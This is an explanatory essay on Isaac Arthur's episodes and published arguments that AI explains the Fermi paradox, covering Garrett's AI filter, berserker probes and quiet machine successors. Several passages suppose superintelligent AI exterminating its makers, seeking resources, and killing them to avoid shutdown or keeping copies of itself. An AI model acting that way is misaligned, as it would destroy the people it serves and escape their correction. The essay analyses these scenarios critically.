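# Isaac Arthur on artificial intelligence and the Fermi paradox

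## Isaac Arthur's Fermi paradox series

Isaac Arthur is an American science communicator who writes, produces and narrates *Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur* (SFIA), a video and podcast series on space colonization, very large engineering projects and the far future of civilization. Many episodes concern the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the many chances for alien civilizations to arise and the absence of any sign of them. These episodes consider that artificial intelligence might end civilizations before they spread between the stars, or might itself spread between the stars after the species that built it has gone.

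Arthur earned a physics degree from Kent State University in 2001, served in the US Army from 2003 to 2010, and sits on the board of elections in Ashtabula County, Ohio. SFIA is therefore a popularizer's work, though technically literate, and much of it collects and compares other people's arguments. In March 2023 the National Space Society, a US organization that promotes space settlement, made Arthur its president. The society's board elects its volunteer officers for two-year terms, according to its *NSS Leadership* page, so his first term ended in 2025. He evidently stayed on, since the society's release about its 2026 conference, *Astronauts and Space Leaders to Appear* (2026), quotes him as president, and the podcast directory page Symby's *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur*, with episodes up to 20 August 2026, still gives him the title.

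As of June 2026, Play Podcasts' directory page for *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur* listed 1,202 entries totalling about 680 hours of audio, with a median entry length of 31 minutes. There are fewer separate programmes than entries because most programmes appear twice, once in the ordinary version and once as narration only.

A typical Fermi paradox episode takes one proposed explanation and works through what would have to be true for it to hold. The chapter list of *The Zoo Hypothesis and the Fermi Paradox* (2026) is a good example. Arthur opens with the idea that aliens are deliberately leaving us alone. By the fifth minute he has set it against what he calls the Dyson dilemma, roughly the question of why we see no stars wrapped in energy collectors. He then asks who would run such a zoo, why they would bother and how they would enforce the rules on everyone else. From about the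 twenty-fifth minute he covers how the zoo could fail, including leaks, accidents, dissidents and the difficulty of keeping a secret perfectly. This focus on administration suits the subject, since many answers to the paradox depend on somebody keeping up a policy for millions of years.

### The paradox, the probes and the filter

*SSC Journal Club* (2018), a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, explains the Fermi paradox in two steps. The galaxy has so many stars that even if each had only a tiny chance of producing aliens, there should be thousands of civilizations near us. Any that arose millions of years ago would have had time to settle the galaxy or do something else too dramatic to miss.

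The second step rests on a calculation that the astrophysicist Michael Hart published in 1975. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts that a civilization could send probes throughout the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light, and that Hart put the upper limit at 2 million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so even the upper limit is less than one five-thousandth of its age.

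In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler made the argument harder to rebut by adding self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on to other stars. They are also called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose theory of self-reproducing machines Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966. The builders need to build only the first few probes. If every probe makes one copy of itself at each stop and both then travel on, the number doubles each round, and 37 doublings give more probes than the galaxy has stars (taking the usual figure of about 100 billion). The time needed to reach them all then depends mainly on travel time and hardly at all on the builders' wealth. Such a probe would also need considerable artificial intelligence to find and refine ore, build a factory and repair itself light-years from any help,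 so AI was part of the strongest version of the paradox well before anyone proposed it as the answer.

According to Centauri Dreams (2026), if just one civilization had sent out such probes, they should have reached every star by now. An explanation for the silence therefore has to apply to every civilization, not just most of them.

Both steps have critics. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, raises problems with the replication itself, which Tipler assumes is achievable. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord challenged the first step in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, the 2018 paper that Alexander's post discusses. The usual method is to take the Drake equation, a chain of factors such as the share of planets that develop life, and multiply together a best guess for each. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord objected that this hides how little we know.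 In their toy example, nine factors could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Multiplying the middle values gives a hundred civilizations, which makes an empty galaxy seem extremely unlikely. But when each factor varies over its range, the galaxy is empty about one time in five. On this view, there may be little left for a theory in which AI silences civilizations to explain.

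People who still think the Fermi paradox needs explaining often appeal to the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever step or steps stop nearly all matter from becoming a visible, spreading civilization. An early filter acts before a species has technology. Perhaps life almost never starts, or almost never gets past single cells. A late filter acts afterwards, for example through self-destruction or failure to leave the home system. The difference matters to us because we are already past the early steps.

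The more species get past an early filter, the more effective a late filter must be to explain why we see none. Suppose, for illustration, that one star in a million produces a technological species. Among 100 billion stars, that makes 100,000 such species over the galaxy's history. If none has become visible, something must have stopped practically all of them later on. A late filter that worked 99 percent of the time would leave a thousand survivors, any one of which could have filled the galaxy with probes. If instead only one star in 100 billion produces a technological species, no late filter is needed. Anyone who proposes AI as the filter must therefore hold that technological species are fairly common and that AI stops them with almost no exceptions. The astronomer Michael Garrett is the best-known recent proponent, and Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi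 Question?* (2024) describes his suggestion that advanced AI limits the lifetime of any technological civilization.

The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. It fits awkwardly into the argument because a more capable AI is easier to imagine destroying its makers, but also easier to imagine building probes and crossing the galaxy on its own.

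### Arthur's test for a solution

In *Late Filters*, a November 2019 episode, Arthur says that any proposed solution to the Fermi paradox must explain why we detect no advanced civilizations with our current methods.

A solution to the Fermi paradox has to explain why we detect no other civilizations, which doesn't require that none exist. A civilization of small, cold computers under the ice of a sunless planet would fit, provided no present instrument could detect it. But present methods go well beyond listening for radio messages. *SETI Explained* (2026), Arthur's survey of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, covers laser searches, Dyson spheres and technosignatures, meaning any physical trace of technology. Machines that never send a signal can still be detectable from what they build and the energy they use.

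The condition is also a problem for answers that leave part of the puzzle unsolved. If every species builds a superintelligence and dies of it, that explains why the builders are missing but not why the superintelligences are. Arthur's three-hour alphabetical survey, *The Fermi Paradox Compendium of Solutions & Terms* (2023), has an entry for solutions that make the paradox worse, and this one seems to fit. Arthur also spends more than five minutes, several times the usual length of an entry, on "Non-Exclusivity", the term writers on the paradox use for the requirement that an explanation hold for every civilization, not just most.

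Some explanations pass this test too easily. The claim that aliens hide perfectly passes by definition, because perfect hiding leaves nothing to find. The test removes bad explanations but doesn't rank the rest, which requires judging how likely each one is. Arthur also makes such judgments in *5 Fermi Paradox Explanations I Love, 7 That Fall Flat* (2025), where he sorts a dozen familiar explanations into those that make sense and those that only sound good.

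### The episodes that bear on AI

Arthur's website has a short description of each episode and, for some, a list of timed chapters, but not the full argument in text. The main episodes are listed below by date, each with the question from its description or title.

- *Late Filters* (November 2019): what could stop a species after it has developed technology?
- *The Fermi Paradox: Digital Empires & Miniaturization* (December 2021): if aliens upload their minds and live in compact virtual worlds, is that why we do not see them?
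- *The Fermi Paradox: Technological Timebombs* (August 2022): do the technologies that a species needs for star travel lead inevitably to catastrophe?
- *The Great Filter* (September 2023): why might life, or intelligent life, be rare?
- The *Compendium* (November 2023): what are all the proposed answers? It has more than ninety entries, and those on berserkers, post-biological civilizations and the technological singularity get about a minute and a half each.
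- *The Fermi Paradox & Zombie AI* (April 2025): are abandoned or self-replicating machines, which have outlasted their makers, hidden around the galaxy?
- *Post-Biological Civilizations* (May 2025, a date from Universe Monitor's *Latest videos from Isaac Arthur*): what is life like "beyond flesh and bone"?
- *Ancient Machine Monitors* (May 2025, with credits dated a year earlier): might old machines still be guarding planets or civilizations?
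- *The 10 Best Great Filters That Could Explain the Fermi Paradox* (September 2025): which filter, "from abiogenesis to AI", best fits the data?
- *Berserker Aliens* (after August 2025): is something hunting advanced life? A berserker is a self-replicating machine that seeks out and destroys other civilizations, and the name comes from stories that Fred Saberhagen began publishing in 1963. Arthur bills the idea as the deadliest answer to the paradox.
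- *Don’t Panic* (May 2026): how do the real risks and limits of AI compare with the headlines?
- *The Zoo Hypothesis and the Fermi Paradox* (May 2026): are advanced civilizations hiding from us on purpose?

In his September 2025 ranking, Arthur puts late filters at number one, under the heading of surviving technology, surviving ourselves and expanding beyond the home system. This group includes AI along with every other way a technological species might fail, so the ranking does not show that Arthur considers AI the likeliest filter. He spends about four minutes on the whole group at the end of a 39-minute episode. The countdown also runs very nearly in the order in which the steps happen, from a habitable planet through the origin of life and complex cells to tool-using intelligence. Late filters would therefore come last, and take the top place, whatever their strength.

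Other episodes cover AI without mentioning the paradox in their titles. LanguaTalk's list of *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur* episodes from the second half of 2025 includes *After the Singularity* (28 August), *Jupiter Brains & Mega Minds* (31 August), *AI Alignment* (16 October) and *Caretaker AI & Genius Loci* (26 October). Arthur has also addressed the visibility of alien civilizations in *Absent Megastructures*, on why we see no giant alien constructions, and in an episode on the "grabby aliens" model, in which several thousand immense alien empires may already exist.

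Arthur seems to have turned to other subjects since May 2026. *Merging with Alien Civilizations* came out on 4 June. The titles listed on Symby from 21 July to 20 August concern subjects such as space habitats, lunar mass drivers and fluorine-based life, and the Fermi paradox does not appear in any of them. The most closely related episode, from 9 August, is about whether we live in a simulation.

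### Three claims about AI and the silence

Discussions of AI and the Fermi paradox, Arthur's included, involve three claims that are easy to run together.

One version of the AI explanation is that AI destroys civilizations, which makes it a late filter. Most people have this version in mind when they hear that AI might explain the silence. To pass Arthur's test, it has to account for what happens to the AI afterwards and why no species escapes.

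Another possibility is that machines replace their makers and then stay quiet or hidden. The makers need not die violently. They might upload themselves or dwindle, leaving what this literature calls a machine successor, an AI or machine civilization that carries on after its builders. This explanation requires a reason for staying quiet that holds over a very long time for machines of many different origins, including the occasional one that would rather expand.

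The last is that machines replace their makers and should be visible, which does not solve the paradox. If machine successors are common and tend to build on the scale of stars, we should see their structures. We seem not to, and that is evidence about how often anyone gets as far as building such machines.

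## AI as the event that ends civilizations

A late filter can explain the Fermi paradox only if almost no technological species escapes it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2008 that random natural disasters are poor candidates, because some species would be lucky enough to avoid asteroids and supervolcanoes and would go on to colonize space. He thought the dangers of technological discovery, including AI, were better candidates. Any species that builds computers will presumably try to make them more capable, so a danger that comes with capable computers could threaten every such species.

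### Garrett's race between AI and space settlement

Garrett (2024) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. Garrett, who works at the University of Manchester's Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that each develops AI, and then superintelligence, early in its technical history.

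On this account, the danger begins before superintelligence. Rival groups within a species turn AI into a weapon, automated systems make decisions faster than anyone intended, and a conflict escalates into something like global thermonuclear war. A species that survives this must then live with a superintelligence that no longer needs it. Such a machine might see creatures that use up energy and space as a nuisance and could remove them quickly, for instance with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, since an AI would gain little from a body that is hard to maintain, limited in processing power and quick to decay.

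Settling other planets would reduce the risk. If AI destroyed one world, the inhabitants of others could learn from the disaster, and a species could try out advanced AI in isolated outposts first. But AI depends mostly on computation and data, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and a hostile environment. Garrett thinks that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or centuries. If the same is true for every species, each will face the danger from AI while it still lives on one planet.

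Garrett concludes that a technical civilization typically lasts 100 to 200 years, and puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation:

N = R* · fp · ne · fl · fi · ft · L

Here N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy that are now communicating by radio. The first three factors (the rate of star formation, the share of stars with planets and the number of suitable planets in each system) multiply to about 0.1 a year. The next three are the chances of life, intelligence and technology. Nobody knows these chances. Garrett uses an optimistic combined value of 0.1 but notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. With his value, 0.01 new civilizations appear each year, so N = 0.01 L, which comes to one or two. Present radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time and would probably miss them.

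The calculation shows that short lifetimes are consistent with the silence, but not that AI causes them. Any catastrophe at the same age would give the same N, and so could longer-lived civilizations that arose less often. If the three biological factors multiplied to one in ten million, civilizations could last 100 million years and there would still be only about one at a time.

Another difficulty is that L is an average and therefore very sensitive to exceptions. Garrett writes that "almost all" technical civilizations collapse and, in a popular summary for The Conversation, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, that the threshold stops "most life" from becoming spacefaring. If one civilization in a million escaped and lasted a billion years, Garrett's rate would imply about ten such survivors in the galaxy today, some of them hundreds of millions of years old. Any one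 of them would have had time to settle the galaxy many times over.

The race between AI and space settlement may also be closer than it looks. Garrett grants that AI will probably be a key tool for the breakthroughs settlement needs, in which case faster AI would also speed up settlement. Distance protects against only some AI disasters. A colony on another planet could survive a nuclear war at home, but one reader of Centauri Dreams objected that superintelligent machines would reach any colony before the colonists did. This would make the filter harder to escape, but it assumes that the AI travels through space.

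### Bailey's argument by elimination

Mark Bailey, who chairs the department of cyber intelligence and data science at National Intelligence University, wrote *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023) for the US intelligence community. Bailey arrives at AI by ruling out other threats. Natural disasters seem too rare. Bailey cites a 2019 estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, or about 1.4 percent at most over Garrett's 200 years. Climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and humanity has survived them so far. That leaves technologies that are harder to control, above all AI.

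To explain why AI would turn on its makers, Bailey compares it to a second intelligent species on the same planet and cites the Neanderthals, who died out after sharing the planet with us. The essay also borrows two theses from Bostrom. The first is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so an intelligent machine need not share our goals. The second is that most goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with whoever has those resources now.

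Bailey's process of elimination works less well on early filters. Bailey rejects the idea that life rarely starts, arguing that we should assume Earth is typical. But anyone who asks how often life starts must live on a planet where it did, even if that is rare. Bailey applies this reasoning to asteroid impacts, where our survival biases the record we can see, and it seems to apply equally to the origin of life.

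### AI among Arthur's technological dangers

Arthur tends to present AI as one danger among several. His early survey *Fermi Paradox Apocalypse How* (2015) covers "everything from Biowarfare and AI to Nukes and Grey Goo" (runaway nanomachines that turn everything into copies of themselves). *Late Filters* (2019) is similarly broad.

In a later episode, *Technological Timebombs* (2022), Arthur asks whether the technologies a species needs to reach space and travel to the stars inevitably lead to catastrophe. In *Timebombs* (2024), he asks more broadly whether the pursuit of technology, "and civilization itself", could doom humanity.

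The 2022 question is subtly different from Garrett's. For Garrett, the danger is that AI arrives before space settlement, so a species that held AI back could in principle spend a thousand years building colonies and then be fairly safe. But if star travel requires the dangerous technology, a species that avoids it stays at home and one that develops it dies, so neither becomes visible. AI is a reasonable candidate for such a technology because self-replicating probes would depend on it. This seems to be a better filter than Garrett's, which some species might escape by settling space before they develop AI.

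In *The 10 Best Great Filters That Could Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2025), AI has no separate entry but shares the top place with other late filters. Arthur promises to rank the candidates and test them against the data. His countdown clearly departs from chronological order only once, by placing long-term climate stability, which a planet needs from the start, at number three. The order may therefore also reflect some judgment of importance.

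### The machines left behind

An AI that exterminates its makers survives them. If it can defeat a technological species, it can probably also mine asteroids, build power stations and launch probes. Any explanation of the silence must then also account for the absence of the machines.

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about AI risk, made this objection in 2010 in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. Robin Hanson wrote in a parenthesis that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis argued the point at more length in the 2015 essay *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter*. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a LessWrong post, quotes Hanson's remark and explains the reasoning. An unfriendly AI that spreads through space is itself expanding and lasting, so it is one of the things that the Great Filter prevents.

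If AIs destroy the civilizations that build them and then outlast them, machine civilizations could greatly outnumber biological ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1 new civilizations arise in the galaxy each year and that each lasts 200 years. At any time there are 0.1 × 200 = 20 of them, which are easy to miss among 100 billion stars. Now suppose that each civilization's AI destroys it and then lasts a billion years. After a billion years, the galaxy contains 0.1 × 1,000,000,000 = 100 million machine civilizations, or five million for every biological one.

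With Garrett's rate of 0.01 a year, the totals fall to 2 biological civilizations and 10 million machine ones, but the ratio doesn't change, because it depends only on how long each kind lasts. The argument also holds if machine civilizations last much less than a billion years. At the illustrative rate, there would still be 100,000 of them if they lasted a million years. All these figures assume that the machines never leave home or copy themselves to other stars.

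Garrett notes that a post-biological civilization would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread through the galaxy despite long travel times. He takes the absence of such civilizations as further evidence of a filter that halts technical civilizations within a few centuries. The absence is reasonable evidence for some kind of filter, but it counts against a filter made of successful superintelligences. Soon after the paper appeared, Centauri Dreams observed that the lifespan of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilizations but not to the machines that replace them. The LessWrong post *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* puts the new puzzle as "Where are all the machines?"

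The same difficulty is more serious for Bailey. The machines in Bailey's essay seek resources and power whatever their final goals, and Bailey suggests that they may already be spreading through the cosmos and extinguishing biological rivals. Such machines ought to be among the easiest to notice, unless they also have some reason to keep quiet. Arthur assumes from the start that they are quiet. *The Fermi Paradox & Zombie AI* concerns rogue machines "quietly outlasting their creators", and its explanation for why we don't see them depends mostly on that quietness.

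Readers of the post on unfriendly AI discussed one possible reason we don't see the machines, which is that they spread at almost the speed of light. A probe that crosses the galaxy's 100,000 light-years at 99.9 percent of the speed of light arrives only about 100 years after the light from its departure. A young species could therefore see an empty sky until shortly before the machines reached it. Our own existence is unsurprising too, because a species can only evolve on a planet that the machines haven't yet taken.

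This explanation is hard to reconcile with how late we appeared. If such waves of expansion were common, they would have taken most planets long ago, and almost all species that ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier in the universe's history than we do. Earth has been open to colonization for more than four billion years. Fast expansion can explain why we don't see an approaching wave, but it makes the fact that none has already arrived more puzzling.

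The people most worried about AI did not necessarily use it to explain the silence. The same post describes the Singularity Institute's main role as understanding and reducing the threat from AI, and one commenter wrote that people there had always thought unfriendly AI made the Great Filter more puzzling. If AI isn't the late filter, anyone who believes in one needs another candidate. *Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010) shows how powerful a late filter might have to be. We can see more than 10^20 stars but no interstellar civilization, so the whole filter must cut the odds by a factor of at least 10^20. If just a tenth of it, measured logarithmically, lies ahead of us, that part cuts our chance of ever starting a visible wave of colonization by a factor of 10^2, to below 1 percent.

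### Disasters that leave no machines

The objection assumes that the AI survives, so it does not apply to Garrett's scenario in which thermonuclear war destroys "both artificial and biological technical civilisations". Military AI that depends on power stations and chip factories run by its makers would not last long without them.

An AI could also kill its makers, deliberately or through indifference, and then fail. For example, a system that designs viruses for one side in a war might be good enough at biology to wipe out its makers but unable to keep its own electricity running. A few weeks later, neither a biological nor a machine civilization would be left.

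Either disaster could happen, but a filter requires one or the other nearly every time. In the illustration above, 100 million civilizations arise over a billion years. They would leave fewer than one lasting machine successor on average only if fewer than one in 100 million of them produced one. War looks far too erratic to prevent successors that reliably. Some species would have a single government by the time they built AI, or would stop fighting after the first exchange. Others would leave survivors, who might need 10,000 years to rebuild and would then face the same danger again. That is a short time in the life of a galaxy, so such a species could have many attempts.

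An AI that kills its makers and then fails must have a narrow range of ability, enough to destroy an entire species but not enough to maintain a power grid or make spare parts. Garrett accepts that ordinary AI may need its makers' support, but finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. A machine that could plan ahead would presumably wait until it no longer needed them. If a weaker AI tried to kill its makers and failed, the survivors might well build a stronger one.

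If technological species are rare to begin with, AI has to destroy a smaller share of them to explain why we see no others. Suppose only a hundred had ever arisen among the galaxy's 100 billion stars. A danger that destroyed 99 percent of them, along with their machines, would leave about one. AI could then be a real but small part of the filter, cutting the odds by a factor of 100 after early steps had cut them by a factor of a billion.

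### Aliens as a deterrent

In *Aliens vs AI* (2024), Arthur asks whether aliens or AI would be the worse threat to humanity, and which would win a fight between them. An AI thinking of attacking its makers might have to consider that it could end up fighting aliens too. If powerful aliens could be watching, and might see an AI that exterminates its makers as a danger to themselves, leaving humanity alone could be the safer choice.

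The forum post *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes broadcasting a warning that Earth may soon produce an unfriendly superintelligence. A defender compares this to shouting out of an open window that a man called Jack is in the room and about to kill you. You don't know whether there are police outside, but you hope the shout will change what Jack does. A critic in the discussion thought the broadcast would make no difference, because an AI can worry about aliens whether or not we have called them.

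Deterrence weakens the case for AI as a filter that explains the Fermi paradox, because wherever it succeeded, the AI's makers would survive and we would again have to explain why we can't see them. It also depends on the AI taking the possibility of aliens seriously, and the AI would see the same empty sky we do. The threat would probably be most effective while the AI was still unsure what was out there, and would become less effective with each search that found nothing.

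## Machine successors that stay quiet, hide or attack

In *AI Aliens*, Arthur (2019) asks what an artificial intelligence built by aliens might look like, how we might meet one, and whether such machines are the only aliens we will ever meet. The main reason to expect machines is that they might last far longer than their makers.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, estimated how likely machines are to be the dominant detectable intelligence in the Milky Way by running two linked versions of the Drake equation at least 100,000 times, with each factor drawn at random from a wide range. In the model, machine civilizations need an extra step to arise, so they are less common at the start than biological ones, but they last longer (a median of a million years against a thousand). In the base case, machines were dominant in 48.2 percent of runs, biological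 species in 15.7 percent and neither in 36.1 percent.

Part of the machines' lead comes from a scoring rule. De Visscher assumed that machines spread faster, so any run with at least one civilization of each kind counted for the machines. When both kinds had the same range of lifetimes, biological civilizations were roughly 100 times as numerous, yet 48.0 percent of runs counted for machines and 29.1 percent for biological civilizations. Machines may well spread faster, but that should also make them easier to notice, so their dominance alone would not explain the galaxy's silence.

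### Quiet machines

The British astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that chemistry limits the size and power of organic brains, and that machines may overtake us within a century or two. The machines would not need water or air, might prefer deep space to a planet, and could last for billions of years. Rees and Livio do not think this makes the paradox much worse. Natural selection rewarded biological species for competing, but machines will not have gone through it, so they might live "quiet, contemplative lives".

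A long life might also make machines cautious. In *Xenology*, the science fiction writer David Brin reports William Newman and Carl Sagan's suggestion that beings with indefinite lifespans could become so averse to risk that they stop expanding.

At most, this shows that a machine civilization could stay at home. Rees and Livio say only that machines "need not" be expansionist. They also expect that we won't be able to understand the machines' motives, in which case we can hardly be confident that those motives always favor contemplation.

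Selection could also start again among the machines. Suppose that 999 machine civilizations never copy themselves, but the thousandth makes a copy every 10,000 years, and so does each of its copies. After 100,000 years, the expanding kind number 1,024 and are the majority. Brin makes a similar point about human colonists. Those who restrain themselves can't force their tradition on people who travel far away, so selfish colonies are likely to spread faster.

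Quietness is especially hard to explain in an AI that has killed its makers. It has already taken drastic action to get or protect something, and it would be odd if it had no further ambitions once they were dead. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, expects any extraterrestrial civilization to have the same drive for survival and resources that Bailey, following Bostrom, expects of AI. A machine that only wanted to think about mathematics might kill its makers because they were about to switch it off, but it would then also have a reason to keep a spare copy of itself elsewhere. The objection is much weaker if the makers uploaded themselves or died out peacefully, because their successors needn't have been aggressive.

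Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, develops the idea of a spare copy into a theory of the Fermi paradox. The theory concerns civilizations with AI-run industry that can maintain and extend itself beyond the home planet. Such a civilization could cheaply send small probes to other stars, carrying archives, instruments and perhaps genomes. Ivliev's example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light, or about 3 × 10^6 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is

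½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10^6)² = 4.5 × 10^13 joules.

The 4.5 × 10^13 joules for one probe is about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near Earth's orbit in nine hours. Ivliev imagines launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. That would take an average of 1.4 megawatts, roughly the output of one large wind turbine. By Ivliev's estimate, a civilization using energy on the scale of a whole planet would have at least 10^16 watts, so the project would use about one part in seven billion of that. These figures leave out losses at launch and the energy needed to stop at the other end, but the available power could easily cover both.

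Ivliev puts the case for sending the probes as an inequality:

pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would destroy a civilization with no backup elsewhere, V is how much the civilization values its own survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy budget that the probes would use. Since c is tiny, even a small p is enough to justify the probes. Ivliev is replying to Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AI would turn against galactic expansion if the motives for it were mostly prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks a rational AI would still want backups.

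The inequality counts energy as the only drawback. A distant copy might change its goals, build its own industry and return as a rival, so a cautious machine might consider one home safer than two. This seems a better reason to stay quiet than a love of contemplation, because even an ambitious machine could accept it. But it only works if having copies is more dangerous than having none, which presumably varies between civilizations.

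Ivliev allows that alien AI probes could be too faint to detect, but prefers the explanation that no old civilization near enough to reach us ever built them. On this view, AI makes the paradox harder to resolve, and the filter comes before self-sustaining industry in space. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* presented Ivliev's paper as suggesting that aliens may have outsourced exploration to superintelligent AI, which could easily lead readers to conclude that quiet probes are all around us.

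### Hidden machines

Zombie AI, Arthur's term for machines that outlast their makers, may be "abandoned or self-replicating". An abandoned machine needs no motive for keeping quiet. We might never notice a broken alien probe the size of a car drifting through the outer solar system. But relics like this don't explain what happened to their makers, who must have died out or stayed at home for some other reason.

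Self-replicating remnants are much harder to hide because their numbers grow. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that this growth requires the machines to copy themselves faster than they fail. Hiding also takes some foresight, and a mindless replicator that had lost its original purpose would have no reason to stop copying itself or avoid being seen. The more zombie-like it was, the less we should expect it to hide.

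A machine with a job to do is a better candidate for staying hidden. In *Ancient Machine Monitors*, Arthur considers guardians ranging from "Clarke's Sentinel to deep-space defense systems". In Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Sentinel", explorers on the Moon find a device that aliens apparently left to alert its makers when someone from Earth could reach it. There is good reason to make such a monitor small and inconspicuous, and one per interesting planet might be enough.

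This explains why the monitors are silent, but not why the civilization that sent them, or any other, is silent too. Ivliev objects that hidden presence works as a general solution only if every old civilization and probe stays below the limits of detection and avoids using resources on a large scale. Monitors might be part of an answer if they also stopped everyone else from expanding. In *Ancient Alien Artifacts*, Arthur raises a more threatening possibility, that the silence might conceal "ancient machines, monuments, and traps".

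### Hostile machines

Berserkers could make the galaxy silent by force. In his 1983 paper *The 'Great Silence'*, Brin imagined that, say, one species in 10,000 was paranoid or xenophobic enough to send out "deadly probes", which would destroy all the others soon after they discovered radio. Brin found this consistent with all the facts, and it doesn't require life to be rare or aliens to dislike travel. It needs only one hostile civilization, whereas the quiet and hidden versions need cooperation from every civilization that could expand.

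Brin describes two versions in *Xenology*. In Saberhagen's, some civilization accidentally lets the machines loose. In the version by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, a paranoid species deliberately fills the galaxy with self-replicating probes that home in on new radio traffic with powerful bombs.

Life has survived on Earth for more than three billion years, which is good evidence against machines that attack all life, because they have had ample time to find it. Benford's probes are harder to rule out because we have been broadcasting for only about a century. If a probe is waiting d light-years away, our first broadcasts take d years to reach it. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probe then takes another 10d years to reach us. If it can detect those broadcasts and sets out at once, it arrives 11d years after we start broadcasting. Our survival for a century therefore rules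 out such probes within about nine light-years, a region with only a handful of star systems.

The probes can't be too far away either. If a species needs 1,000 years after its first broadcast to launch interstellar probes of its own, a berserker has to be within about 90 light-years to stop it in time. Both conditions would be met if the nearest berserker were between nine and 90 light-years from us.

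It would be a strange way to design them, though. A species determined to prevent any competition would do better to put a probe in every star system, where it could react within hours, or better still, to sterilize planets while they had only microbes. Our existence suggests that nobody has done either in our part of the galaxy. Berserkers remain possible, but only if they are thinly spread and leave living planets alone until they detect radio signals.

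Arthur has discussed berserkers since at least *Self Replicating Machines* (2016). In *Berserker Aliens* he calls them the deadliest answer, but that doesn't mean he thinks they are likely. In *5 Fermi Paradox Explanations I Love, 7 That Fall Flat* (2025), he gives "Berserkers & Zombie AI" an 80-second chapter, starting at 23:33, compared with more than three and a half minutes for "Space Is Too Big". The chapter list doesn't mark which explanations he loves. Berserkers and zombie AI come eleventh of thirteen, so they would be among those that fall flat if he follows the order of the title, but he may well mix the two groups.

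### One exception

The explanations that machines stay quiet or hide both face the problem of non-exclusivity. Brin's *The 'Great Silence'* sets out the underlying assumption that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. A single expanding civilization wouldn't need fast probes, since Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* cites a calculation that probes no faster than Voyager could have reached every star within two billion years.

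Suppose that each machine civilization has a 99 percent chance of staying quiet forever, and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.99^n, where n is the number of civilizations. This is about 90 percent for ten civilizations, 37 percent for a hundred and 0.004 percent for a thousand. With the 100 million machine civilizations in the earlier illustration, even a 50 percent chance that all stay quiet would require each to have less than a 1 in 140 million chance of expanding. Quiet machines are a good explanation if there have only ever been a few of them, but then whatever made them so rare explains most of the silence.

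A defender could deny that the decisions are independent. If every sufficiently intelligent mind discovers the same decisive reason to stay at home, a thousand civilizations are no more likely to produce an exception than one. Popov's argument from rationality would provide such a reason if it applied to every possible motive for expansion. But it is hard to think of a reason that would persuade minds with very different goals. A machine that cares only about mathematics might see no point in visiting other stars, while one that wants to preserve as many species as possible would have good reason to go.

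The exception could also try to expand and fail. Marinko has doubts about self-replication, and a civilization whose probes can't make more probes has to supply every star from home. Ivliev relies on local repairs, spare parts and only two or three new probes from each successful one, which is less demanding than perfect replication. Even at that rate, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. But each generation still has to build working successors from local materials, so the scheme does not avoid the engineering problem altogether.

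Or predators might keep the exception in check. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes how a serious copying error could produce probes that no longer recognize their relatives and consume them as raw material. The usual model of predators and prey is a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = kxy − my

The prey probes, x, multiply at rate a, but their numbers fall when they meet predator probes, y. The predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die off at rate m. When prey become scarce, the predators starve, which lets the prey recover. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* gives the length of this cycle as 2π√(τ₁τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the timescales on which the two populations change. With timescales of 1,000 and 10,000 years, each cycle takes about 20,000 years, and both populations survive it.

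These equations can't produce complete extinction, because they allow a population to fall to a fraction of one probe and then recover. In reality, the last prey in a star system might be eaten. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Interstellar Probes* (2019) is more realistic in one respect, because it models probes moving through a network of stars, where survivors from one system can repopulate another. In its model, predators still don't reduce the prey enough to solve the paradox.

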